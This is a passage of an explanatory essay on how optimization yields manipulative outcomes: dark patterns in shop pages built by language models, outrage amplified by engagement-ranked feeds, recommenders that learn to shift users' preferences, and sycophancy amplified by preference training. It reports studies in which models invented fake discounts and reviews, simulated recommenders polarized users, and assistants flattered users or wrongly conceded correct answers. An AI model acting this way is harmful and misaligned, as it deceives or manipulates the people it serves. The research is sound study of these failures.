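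Inspecting finished websites cannot show whether A/B tests selected their dark patterns. Mathur and colleagues estimated in 2019 that at least 11.1% of some 11,000 shopping sites contained dark patterns, according to *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024). But a countdown timer looks the same whether a company chose it through a test, added it at a manager's request or copied it from a competitor. One company may also have chosen the timer through a test, and many others may then have copied it without testing. Companies' own records could settle the question, and Matias wrote in 2024 that a Minnesota law due to take effect the next year would require technology firms to disclose their A/B tests.

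### Dark patterns in pages written by language models

Language models can put dark patterns on a page without any A/B testing. Krauß and colleagues asked 20 people to have ChatGPT build a web page for a fictitious shoe shop, and then to request two rounds of changes to sell more of the shop's own shoe or get more newsletter sign-ups. They kept only sessions in which participants stated the goal and let ChatGPT decide how to reach it. They excluded, for example, a participant who asked it to "force" people to sign up.

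Fourteen of the 20 original pages had no dark patterns. After the two rounds of changes, all 20 had them, with an average of five each. Fake discounts were the most common, closely followed by styling that made one item stand out, such as a larger price or a coloured border. Testimonials and limited-time offers came next. ChatGPT often explained the psychology, recommending countdown timers and "only a few left" messages to create a fear of missing out. It gave only one warning across the 20 sessions, a mild one about a pre-ticked newsletter box.

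The count includes some mild tactics, such as listing the shop's own shoe first. The shop did not exist, so ChatGPT had to invent its prices and reviews. A real owner might replace them, but only one reply suggested using actual customer feedback. The researchers also gave the prompts from five sessions to two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two to six dark patterns per page, while Gemini 1.5 Flash produced at most two, though it sometimes failed to make the requested changes.

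In a larger study, *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models generate 1,080 parts of shopping sites, such as carts, deal banners and cancellation forms. Human coders found at least one dark pattern in 55.8% of them. The rate was 52.5% when the instructions stated no business goal and 68.3% when they told the models to maximize sales, time on site and similar measures. Instructions to follow principles of good usability produced a rate of 46.7%, but the difference from 52.5% could be due to chance.

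These percentages use a broad definition. About a fifth of the instances were colour choices meant to stir emotion, such as a bright red button, which probably misleads few shoppers. Others were more serious, including cancellation forms that only let members pause their membership. The coders also relied on the models' explanations of their designs, which sometimes revealed a purpose that was not clear from the page alone.

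The models most likely copied these tactics from their training data. No shopper used these pages during either study, and the models received no sales figures, so they could not have learned by trial and error what makes people buy. A model trained on click rates to write advertisements would have had such feedback. The studied models' training text does contain many shopping sites and much advice on how to sell, and a request for more sales leads them to reproduce the tactics that usually accompany such requests. Chen and colleagues also told the models to make each part "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website", which makes a high baseline less surprising.

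The mix of dark patterns they found complicates the explanation that the models simply reproduce existing shops. Social pressure and urgency made up 91% of the dark patterns that Mathur and colleagues found on human-made sites, but only 14% of those in the generated parts, where visual tricks and missing information were far more common. Part of the difference probably comes from the task, since a shopping cart on its own has little room for customer testimonials. On the full pages that ChatGPT built for Krauß and colleagues, fake discounts, testimonials and urgency messages outnumbered visual tricks. The models may also have learned from design guides and marketing advice, whose mix of tactics may differ from that of real shops.

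Training on human preferences may have added to the dark patterns the models copied. Raters may like bold, busy pages, and 17 of the 20 people in the ChatGPT study said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their results. Neither study compared a model before and after such training, so we don't know how much it contributed. On present evidence, the models mostly copied these dark patterns from their training data, and the request for sales prompted their use.

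A shop could easily combine the two processes by having a language model write the versions and a bandit algorithm choose among them. Krauß and colleagues imagine a site that goes further and has a model adapt the page to each visitor, using data about that person. Either way, customers could see a dark pattern that no person wrote, chose or asked for.

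## How engagement ranking comes to promote outrage

The ranking model behind a social media feed chooses posts for each user every time the app opens, whereas an A/B test chooses one winning page for everybody. Because other users write the posts, the feed can promote an infuriating one without anyone at the company having written it.

Critics often say that feeds ranked by engagement promote outrage, which can mean three things. The ranking may show people more angry and hostile posts than they would otherwise see. It may do this by working through a cognitive bias rather than by giving people what they want. And the resulting feed may change what people believe, feel or do. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence for the first is much stronger than for the other two.

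### From predictions to a ranking

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. For each post, a model predicts how likely that user is to like it, reply to it, repost it or take other listed actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight set by people at the company, adds up the products and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

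In spring 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its ranking weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In the version that CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* describes, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts. A revision soon halved that ratio, with new weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. By August 2026 the reply weight had fallen to about 5, while the other two were unchanged, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*.

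Suppose the model predicts how one user will respond to two posts, a neighbour's photograph of a garden and an insult aimed at the party the user votes for. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores count only likes, reposts and replies.

| | Garden photograph | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 2% |
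| Score with the revised 2023 weights | 0.255 | 0.305 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.170 | 0.135 |

The user is four times as likely to like the photograph as the insult, but twice as likely to reply to the insult. The 2023 weights rank the insult first, while the 2026 weights rank the photograph first. The insult ranks first when the reply weight is above 8.5. It rises because the model correctly predicts a reply, and both formulas count angry and friendly replies equally.

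*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's guide to the August 2026 code, explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, not counts of what other people did. It is therefore wrong to read them as exchange rates, as people often do, with one reply "worth" ten likes. Replies are also much rarer than likes, so they need a larger weight to affect the ranking at all.

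In the same code, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20 if the author and the viewer follow each other. If this were true for both posts in the example, the insult would again outrank the photograph, by 0.435 to 0.320. Users can counter this because the formula also has large negative weights. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code from early December 2026, a predicted tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 in August. The photograph would rank first again if the predicted chance of that tap were about 0.3 percentage points higher for the insult.

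X keeps changing these weights. By early December, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. The company had also begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to its description, predicted replies to such posts do not count, although Mick could not confirm that this rule was already in force. Other platforms make similar choices. Facebook once gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like.

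### How more engagement can mean less satisfaction

A platform usually takes a longer visit as a sign of a better feed. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), worked out when that inference fails. Their model gives each user two sets of preferences, labelled, as in psychology, System 1 (quick impulses) and System 2 (considered judgement). If the next post appeals to System 1, the user keeps scrolling, regardless of their considered judgement. They use System 2 to decide whether to stay only when the post has no such appeal. The platform can see how long the user stayed but not whether impulse or judgement kept them there.

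A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A user opens a feed in which ten posts are worth reading. Each of these gives System 2 a benefit of 3 points, and viewing any post takes time worth 1 point, so the ten posts leave the user 20 points better off. The remaining posts have no value, but after the tenth post and each one that follows, the user has a probability *p* of being tempted to look at another. This adds an average of *p* / (1 − *p*) posts to the visit.

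With *p* at 0.5, the user reads one extra post, 11 in all, and leaves with 19 points. If the platform finds more tempting filler and *p* rises to 0.95, the user reads 19 extra posts, 29 in all, and leaves with 1 point. At 0.96, the user would be better off not opening the app.

If the platform had instead doubled the number of worthwhile posts and left *p* at 0.5, the user would have read 21 posts and gained 39 points. Even a company that wanted satisfied users would choose the filler if it judged by the length of the visit, because the user read 29 posts with the filler. Whether extra engagement helps or harms the user depends on which property of the content produced it.

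Some kinds of engagement are more prone to this problem than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's article, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan approved of the fact that Twitter's 2023 formula seemed to ignore how long people paused over a tweet, since people pause over things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code does count viewing time but gives it little weight, so it takes about two minutes of predicted viewing to add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

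The model applies to anything tempting, from celebrity gossip to videos of cakes. It explains outrage only if angry posts hold people's attention and people would, on reflection, rather not see them, two conditions that experiments can test.

### Ranked feeds contain more outrage

The effect of ranking is hard to measure because users choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any system. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that each person's engagement-based feed would have shown, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.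 Participants then judged all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much tweets ordinarily differ from one another, and by convention a gap of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they expressed more sadness and anxiety by similar amounts. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. GPT-4's answers to the same questions about the tweets gave broadly the same results.

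The difference looks less dramatic in percentages. Ranking increased the share of angry political tweets, but most of the anger was present without it. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The shares expressing hostility to opponents were 46% and 38%.

An audit of Twitter cannot show which of its many components is responsible. In an experiment published in *Nature* in May 2026, William Brady and colleagues wrote the ranking algorithms themselves. They used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply custom feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans each used one of three randomly assigned feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement,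 as the large platforms do. Another showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the reach of people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. For political posts alone, the difference after the election was 57.3%, according to *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), a Kellogg Insight article from Brady's business school. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political. If the chronological feed had the same share, political posts would have made up a little under 40% of the engagement feed.

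People who had the third feed saw less toxicity and outrage than those on the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. This suggests that a feed can be enjoyable without promoting outrage. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers' engagement algorithm was only an imitation of commercial ones.

The largest experiment on commercial feeds had mixed results. For three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that the Facebook users saw less uncivil content, which fits the findings from Twitter and Bluesky. But users on both platforms saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.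 Meta's ranking had been reducing political content, whereas the engagement feed on Bluesky increased it.

One reason may be that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's algorithm. According to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, the company made emergency changes after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not take these into account. Their experiment may therefore have compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained version of Facebook's ranked feed. The episode does show that what a ranked feed promotes depends on what its owner adds to the engagement formula.

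Some of the outrage would exist even without a ranking model. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg simulated a minimal platform on which language models playing ordinary Americans could post, repost and follow one another. Partisan clusters formed, a few accounts gathered most of the attention, and the more extreme accounts' posts spread further. They tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, but found only modest improvements, and some outcomes got worse. They attribute the problem to emotional reposting, which affects who gains followers. The language models may have been cruder partisans than real people are, so the study is weak evidence about the size of the effect. But it suggests that a chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, because years of reposting have already shaped whom people follow.

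### Whether ranking works through a bias

Milli and colleagues designed their audit to test whether a feed that promotes angry posts is simply giving users what they want. They asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so people's behaviour doesn't match their stated preferences, at least about politics.

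One would expect this pattern if the algorithm exploited an impulse, but the gap is small, and it could also arise if some participants said no to tweets because political opponents wrote them. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 16% came from the participant's political opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed.

A second feed the researchers built supports this reading. It showed each person the ten tweets they most wanted from the 20 or so they had rated, and it contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing opponents' tweets, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Ranking by what people said they wanted reduced the influence of provocation but not of their preference for agreement,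 which is also a bias.

The new feed had only 20 tweets to choose from, and few of them were civil tweets from the other side. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced attacks on opponents without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. Stated preferences also measure something slightly different from what a person enjoys. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts an ideal feed would favour, but their answers partly reflected what they thought other people should see.

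A feed might misread its users' replies in particular, because people reply both to friends and to posts they cannot stand. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants ranked their own values using 19 values from a standard psychological scale, including tradition, caring and personal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. For posts from accounts a person followed, the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

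The researchers compared these lists using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when their orders are reversed. The average correlation was 0.30 between people's own values and the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 between people's own values and those the algorithm amplified. Users had chosen accounts that suited their values, but the algorithm tended to select the posts that suited them less.

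The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans. The algorithm gave more prominence to posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and social order, and less to posts expressing care for others.

Epstein and colleagues then looked at what people did during the next 24 hours. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to showed almost no match (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts like it, argue with those as well, and train the system further.

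This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The behavioural data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The researchers measured values, not anger, and they say that the proposed loop still needs a causal test. A simpler explanation also fits their data. Across the platform, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so Democrats might see mismatched posts because those posts are popular, regardless of what they reply to. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes beyond the data in claiming that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite.

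After the study came out, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave it some support. He said that the reply predictor had contributed more than anything else to people seeing "ragebait", posts written to infuriate, and that the company knew angry replies were bringing users more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports his claim that a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This appears to be the friends' exception in the published code, which adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, quadrupling it. Bier offered no supporting figures, but an insider's account of what happened when the company changed the weight is better evidence of cause than a correlation found from outside.

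Brady told Kellogg Insight that engagement algorithms learn people's tendency to attend to moral, emotional and group-related information, and then amplify it. Yet hardly anyone in the Bluesky experiment engaged with such posts or with toxic ones, which complicates the idea that feeds exploit a weakness of their typical user. Brady's explanation is that small groups of very active users do most of the extreme posting and most of the reacting, and the algorithm spreads what they react to. On this account, an engagement feed partly exploits the habits of a minority, and everyone else sees the resulting posts. Other people may still have slowed down to look, which likes and replies would not show.

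The case for a bias is therefore strongest for replies on X, where a formula treated a hostile reaction as a reason to show more of the same. For feeds in general, researchers have shown that people get somewhat more political hostility than they say they want, but not how much of the excess comes from each user's own impulses and how much from other people's.

### Whether ranked feeds change people

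The short-term effects are clear but small. In the Twitter audit, people felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier after reading tweets from the engagement-based feed, and 0.17 worse about their political opponents. They also felt 0.12 happier. The audit recorded reactions to individual tweets immediately after people read them, and Milli and colleagues say these effects may not last.

Over eight weeks, the engagement feed on Bluesky changed how participants saw others but did not significantly change what they themselves posted, liked or shared. They came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party, and they judged its norms less accurately. The direction of one error surprised the researchers. According to Kellogg Insight, participants underestimated their network's tolerance of toxic posts, perhaps because they kept seeing users attack those who wrote them. Northwestern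 University's account quotes Brady as saying that participants overestimated it, but his explanation fits only an underestimate.

Earlier experiments on artificial feeds had suggested that engagement ranking would lead people to write more moral and emotional political posts. In four studies with 7,295 people, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that participants who saw an engagement-ranked feed overestimated how normal such posts were, and that this was associated with a stronger intention to write them. A stated intention may not lead to a post, though, and people on Bluesky were posting to a real audience with habits they had formed long before.

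The Meta experiment moved some users to a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms, but the experiment found no significant change in their political attitudes, including how much they disliked the other party. It could not test how ranking affects what people write, because everyone else's feed stayed the same and writers still had the same reasons to produce whatever the algorithm rewards.

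A later experiment on X suggests another reason why switching off a feed algorithm might have so little measurable effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted toward conservative political opinions, while those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If Facebook's ranking had similar lasting effects, three months without it would not have undone them.

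This experiment is the best evidence that a deployed feed algorithm changes political opinions, but it is weak evidence about outrage. It found no significant effect, in either direction, on how much people disliked the other party. Opinions did change on matters such as policy priorities and the war in Ukraine, but that may have been only because people read more from one side. X's algorithm in 2023 also didn't rank posts purely by engagement. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four.

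### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A feed might change people as a side effect, or because changing them raises its score. The second possibility requires an optimizer that takes later clicks into account. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of moderate posts and 30% of partisan ones, but would click on 60% of partisan posts after seeing 20 of them. A recommender that maximizes the next click will always show moderate posts and collect 40 clicks from 100 recommendations. One that maximizes total clicks will show only partisan posts. It will collect 6 clicks from the first 20, two fewer than moderate posts would have gotten, but 48 from the other 80, for a total of 54.

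Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They used reinforcement learning to train recommenders on simulated users whose tastes drifted in response to what they saw. Recommenders that maximized long-term engagement learned to move users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The researchers also trained a model on records of past interactions to predict such shifts before anyone deploys the recommender. They then penalized recommenders for moving users away from a "safe" path, such as the way users' tastes would have developed without interference. The penalized recommenders avoided the manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

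Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found a political version of the same strategy in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023). Their recommender was a Q-learner, the same kind of algorithm that Dezfouli and colleagues used as an artificial player. It repeatedly learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations, because their clicks were then easier to predict.

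In both simulations, the researchers chose how recommendations would change users. It is therefore unclear whether real people's tastes change that easily, and whether a commercial system would have enough data to learn how to change them.

Nobody has yet publicly documented a deployed recommender that shifts its users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy, though the ingredients for one exist. *SlateQ* (2019), by Eugene Ie and colleagues at Google, reports a test on live YouTube traffic of a recommender trained for long-term engagement. X's published formula scores each post by the user's predicted reactions to it and has no term for how the user will change over time. The lasting change that Gauthier and colleagues found on X therefore looks more like a side effect of ranking than a strategy. To tell a side effect from a strategy on a platform that does optimize over months, researchers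 would need to compare versions of the same recommender that optimize for the long term and the short term on real users, and measure those users' tastes by something other than their clicks.

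## How training on human preferences produces sycophancy

A feed can only choose among posts that people have written, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so training can change their content. One well-documented change is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The usual explanation is that raters reward agreement, so RLHF trains the model to agree. Researchers have examined each step of this explanation and found that it holds for some prompts but not others.

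### What raters preferred

Ethan Perez and colleagues demonstrated the behaviour in 2022. They gave models prompts in which imaginary users described their politics or their views on philosophy, then asked a multiple-choice question. Models trained with RLHF tended to choose the answer that matched the user's views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) then examined whether commercial assistants did the same in more ordinary tasks, and whether human feedback was responsible.

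"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

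The researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the paired answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. With a statistical model, they estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being picked when the other features stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, and no feature changed the chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points.

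For the second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the persuasive answer to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to both, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

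These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so some of their mistakes probably came from failing to spot a false answer rather than from preferring agreement. The first test is better evidence of a preference for agreement, and it found a mild one.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training does not seem to be the only cause of sycophancy. If it were, a model would show no sycophancy before this training and more of it as optimization continued, but the history of Claude 2 does not fit this pattern well.

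Sharma and colleagues first used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to the same prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimization. As N rose from 1 to 32, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a wrong attribution. The researchers then measured Claude 2 during its reinforcement learning. As training progressed, the model repeated wrong attributions more often and gave more biased feedback on users' writing.

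Sycophancy was also present when reinforcement learning began, so it must have come from the model's original training text or from the example answers it learned to imitate. Preference training is still partly responsible, because a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, and Claude 2's did not. When the researchers added an explicit request for truthful answers before the conversation, the answers selected using the same reward model were less sycophantic.

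### How optimization amplifies agreement

The results are mixed, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a short mathematical argument to show when optimization increases sycophancy and when it reduces it.

Suppose a user states a false claim. The base model, meaning the model before preference training, gives each possible answer *y* a probability π₀(*y*), and the reward model gives it a score *r*(*y*). RLHF looks for a model whose answers score highly but that stays close to the base model. A number β sets how much the scores count against the pull of the base model, so a larger β means stronger optimization. The ideal solution is

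π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) over the base model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

Now let *A* be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. The share of agreeing answers changes by

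Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

The covariance, taken over the base model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights. Because *A* is a yes/no trait, the formula simplifies to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

Here *p* is the share of the base model's answers that agree, *m*₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the average weight of corrections. Everything except *m*₁ − *m*₀ is always positive, so agreement rises when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀ and falls when it is smaller.

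Suppose the base model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing answers carry twice the weight of corrections. Out of 100 answers, the 20 that agree count as 40 and the 80 corrections still count as 80, so agreement rises to 40 out of 120, or 33%. If every answer within each group has the same reward, doubling β squares the relative weight, from two to four. The 20 agreeing answers then count as 80, and agreement rises to 50%.

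Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), the effect is greatest when the base model agrees about half the time. With the same double weight, a model that agrees 50% of the time rises to 67%, but one that agrees 1% of the time rises to only about 2%. A model that never agreed would stay at zero. In this idealised account, preference training amplifies a tendency that the base model already has, which fits the finding that some sycophancy is present before preference training.

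Rewards usually vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, so a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. If the base model agrees 20% of the time, weak optimization (β = 0.5) lowers this to 17%. The rate is 21% at β = 1 and 58% at β = 2, where the exponential weighting gives the charming answers more weight than all the others combined. A developer who tested the model only under weak optimization would conclude that training reduced sycophancy.

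The scores come from raters' choices, and a mild preference among raters can produce a strong tendency in the model. The standard reward model assumes that the odds of preferring one answer to another depend exponentially on the difference between their rewards. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the agreeing answer gets 1.5 times the weight when β is 1. When β is 5, it gets 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times the weight, and a model that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree about 65% of the time afterward.

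Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimization, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the average of these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correction. Sycophancy can therefore fall even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons, because a few strong preferences for the correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

### On most prompts, corrections score higher

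The formulas assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, so Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They used factual questions in which a user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

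On about 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The researchers call this a reward tilt. It was slightly more common when the user challenged the model than when they suggested an answer.

They then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. As N grew, best-of-N sampling chose sycophantic answers more often on the prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and less often on the rest. Part of this result is expected, because a procedure that picks the highest-scoring answer will tend to pick whichever kind scores higher. But the researchers had measured the tilt on answers from a different model, so it might not have carried over. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the corresponding model without it.

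Sycophancy fell on the other 60 to 70% of prompts. The same procedure, using the same kind of score, therefore moved the model towards flattery on some questions and towards honest correction on others. Optimization pushes a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly on a given prompt, which is not always flattery. This helps explain the mixed results for Claude 2, since different tests contain different mixtures of prompts. It also means a company might see average sycophancy fall while its model becomes more likely to endorse mistakes on a third of the questions.

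The 30 to 40% figure is not a rate for commercial chatbots, because the questions came from benchmarks, the researchers asked for half the answers to be sycophantic, and companies keep the reward models behind their main products private.

### Whether raters want flattery

Agreement is often the right response, so a rater who rewards it may simply be rewarding a correct answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three sets of human ratings. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it.

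In the hh-rlhf dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries. Many of the clearest gaps appeared when users made valid claims. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in hh-rlhf, but slightly disfavoured it in Community Alignment.

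Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple story in which raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. That seems right, but training on weak preferences could still produce sycophancy. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer in hh-rlhf won about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above, where strong optimization more than tripled agreement. The researchers also raise the possibility that a reward model learns to favor agreement when users' claims are valid, then favors it when their claims are false. They did not train any models on these ratings, so the size of either effect is unknown.

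Developers now often replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested this method. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophancy, and asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for them. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

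The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had grown steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 1.7 at step 500. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, but this growth during training is what one would expect if the models were learning it from their scores. However, the effect is small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, emphasising them sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

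Sycophancy may also depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. Someone who believes a false claim will tend to prefer an answer that endorses it, whereas an independent rater may not share the belief. If the conjecture is right, ratings from a chatbot's own users would be more likely to produce sycophancy than ratings from people hired to judge other people's prompts. User ratings contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

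No one has tested this conjecture directly. The large gap for false moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits it, since its voters are real users, while the crowdworkers behind hh-rlhf were only acting as users. But the overall gap was larger in hh-rlhf, and the two datasets differ in many other ways. A direct test would compare ratings from people who wrote the prompts with ratings of the same answers from people who didn't.

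### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from amplifying sycophancy. If an answer agrees with a false claim, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from its score:

λ = ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀) / β

If corrections already carry more weight than agreeing answers, the penalty is zero. In the earlier example, agreeing answers had twice the weight, so with β = 1 the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. This penalty halves the weight of every agreeing answer and brings the share of agreeing answers back from 33% to 20%.

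The model trained with this penalty is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than the base model. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what else the training taught. However, the penalty only prevents an increase, so the 20% that came from the base model remains.

The proof doesn't show how to apply the penalty in practice. A developer would need to know which of a user's claims are false and reliably detect when an answer agrees with them, including when it does so by leaving something out. A model optimized against an imperfect detector might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It is still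 unclear how much less helpful this would make a model.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) notes that even carefully filtered training data can produce sycophantic models, and that nobody has yet established a cure that works during training.

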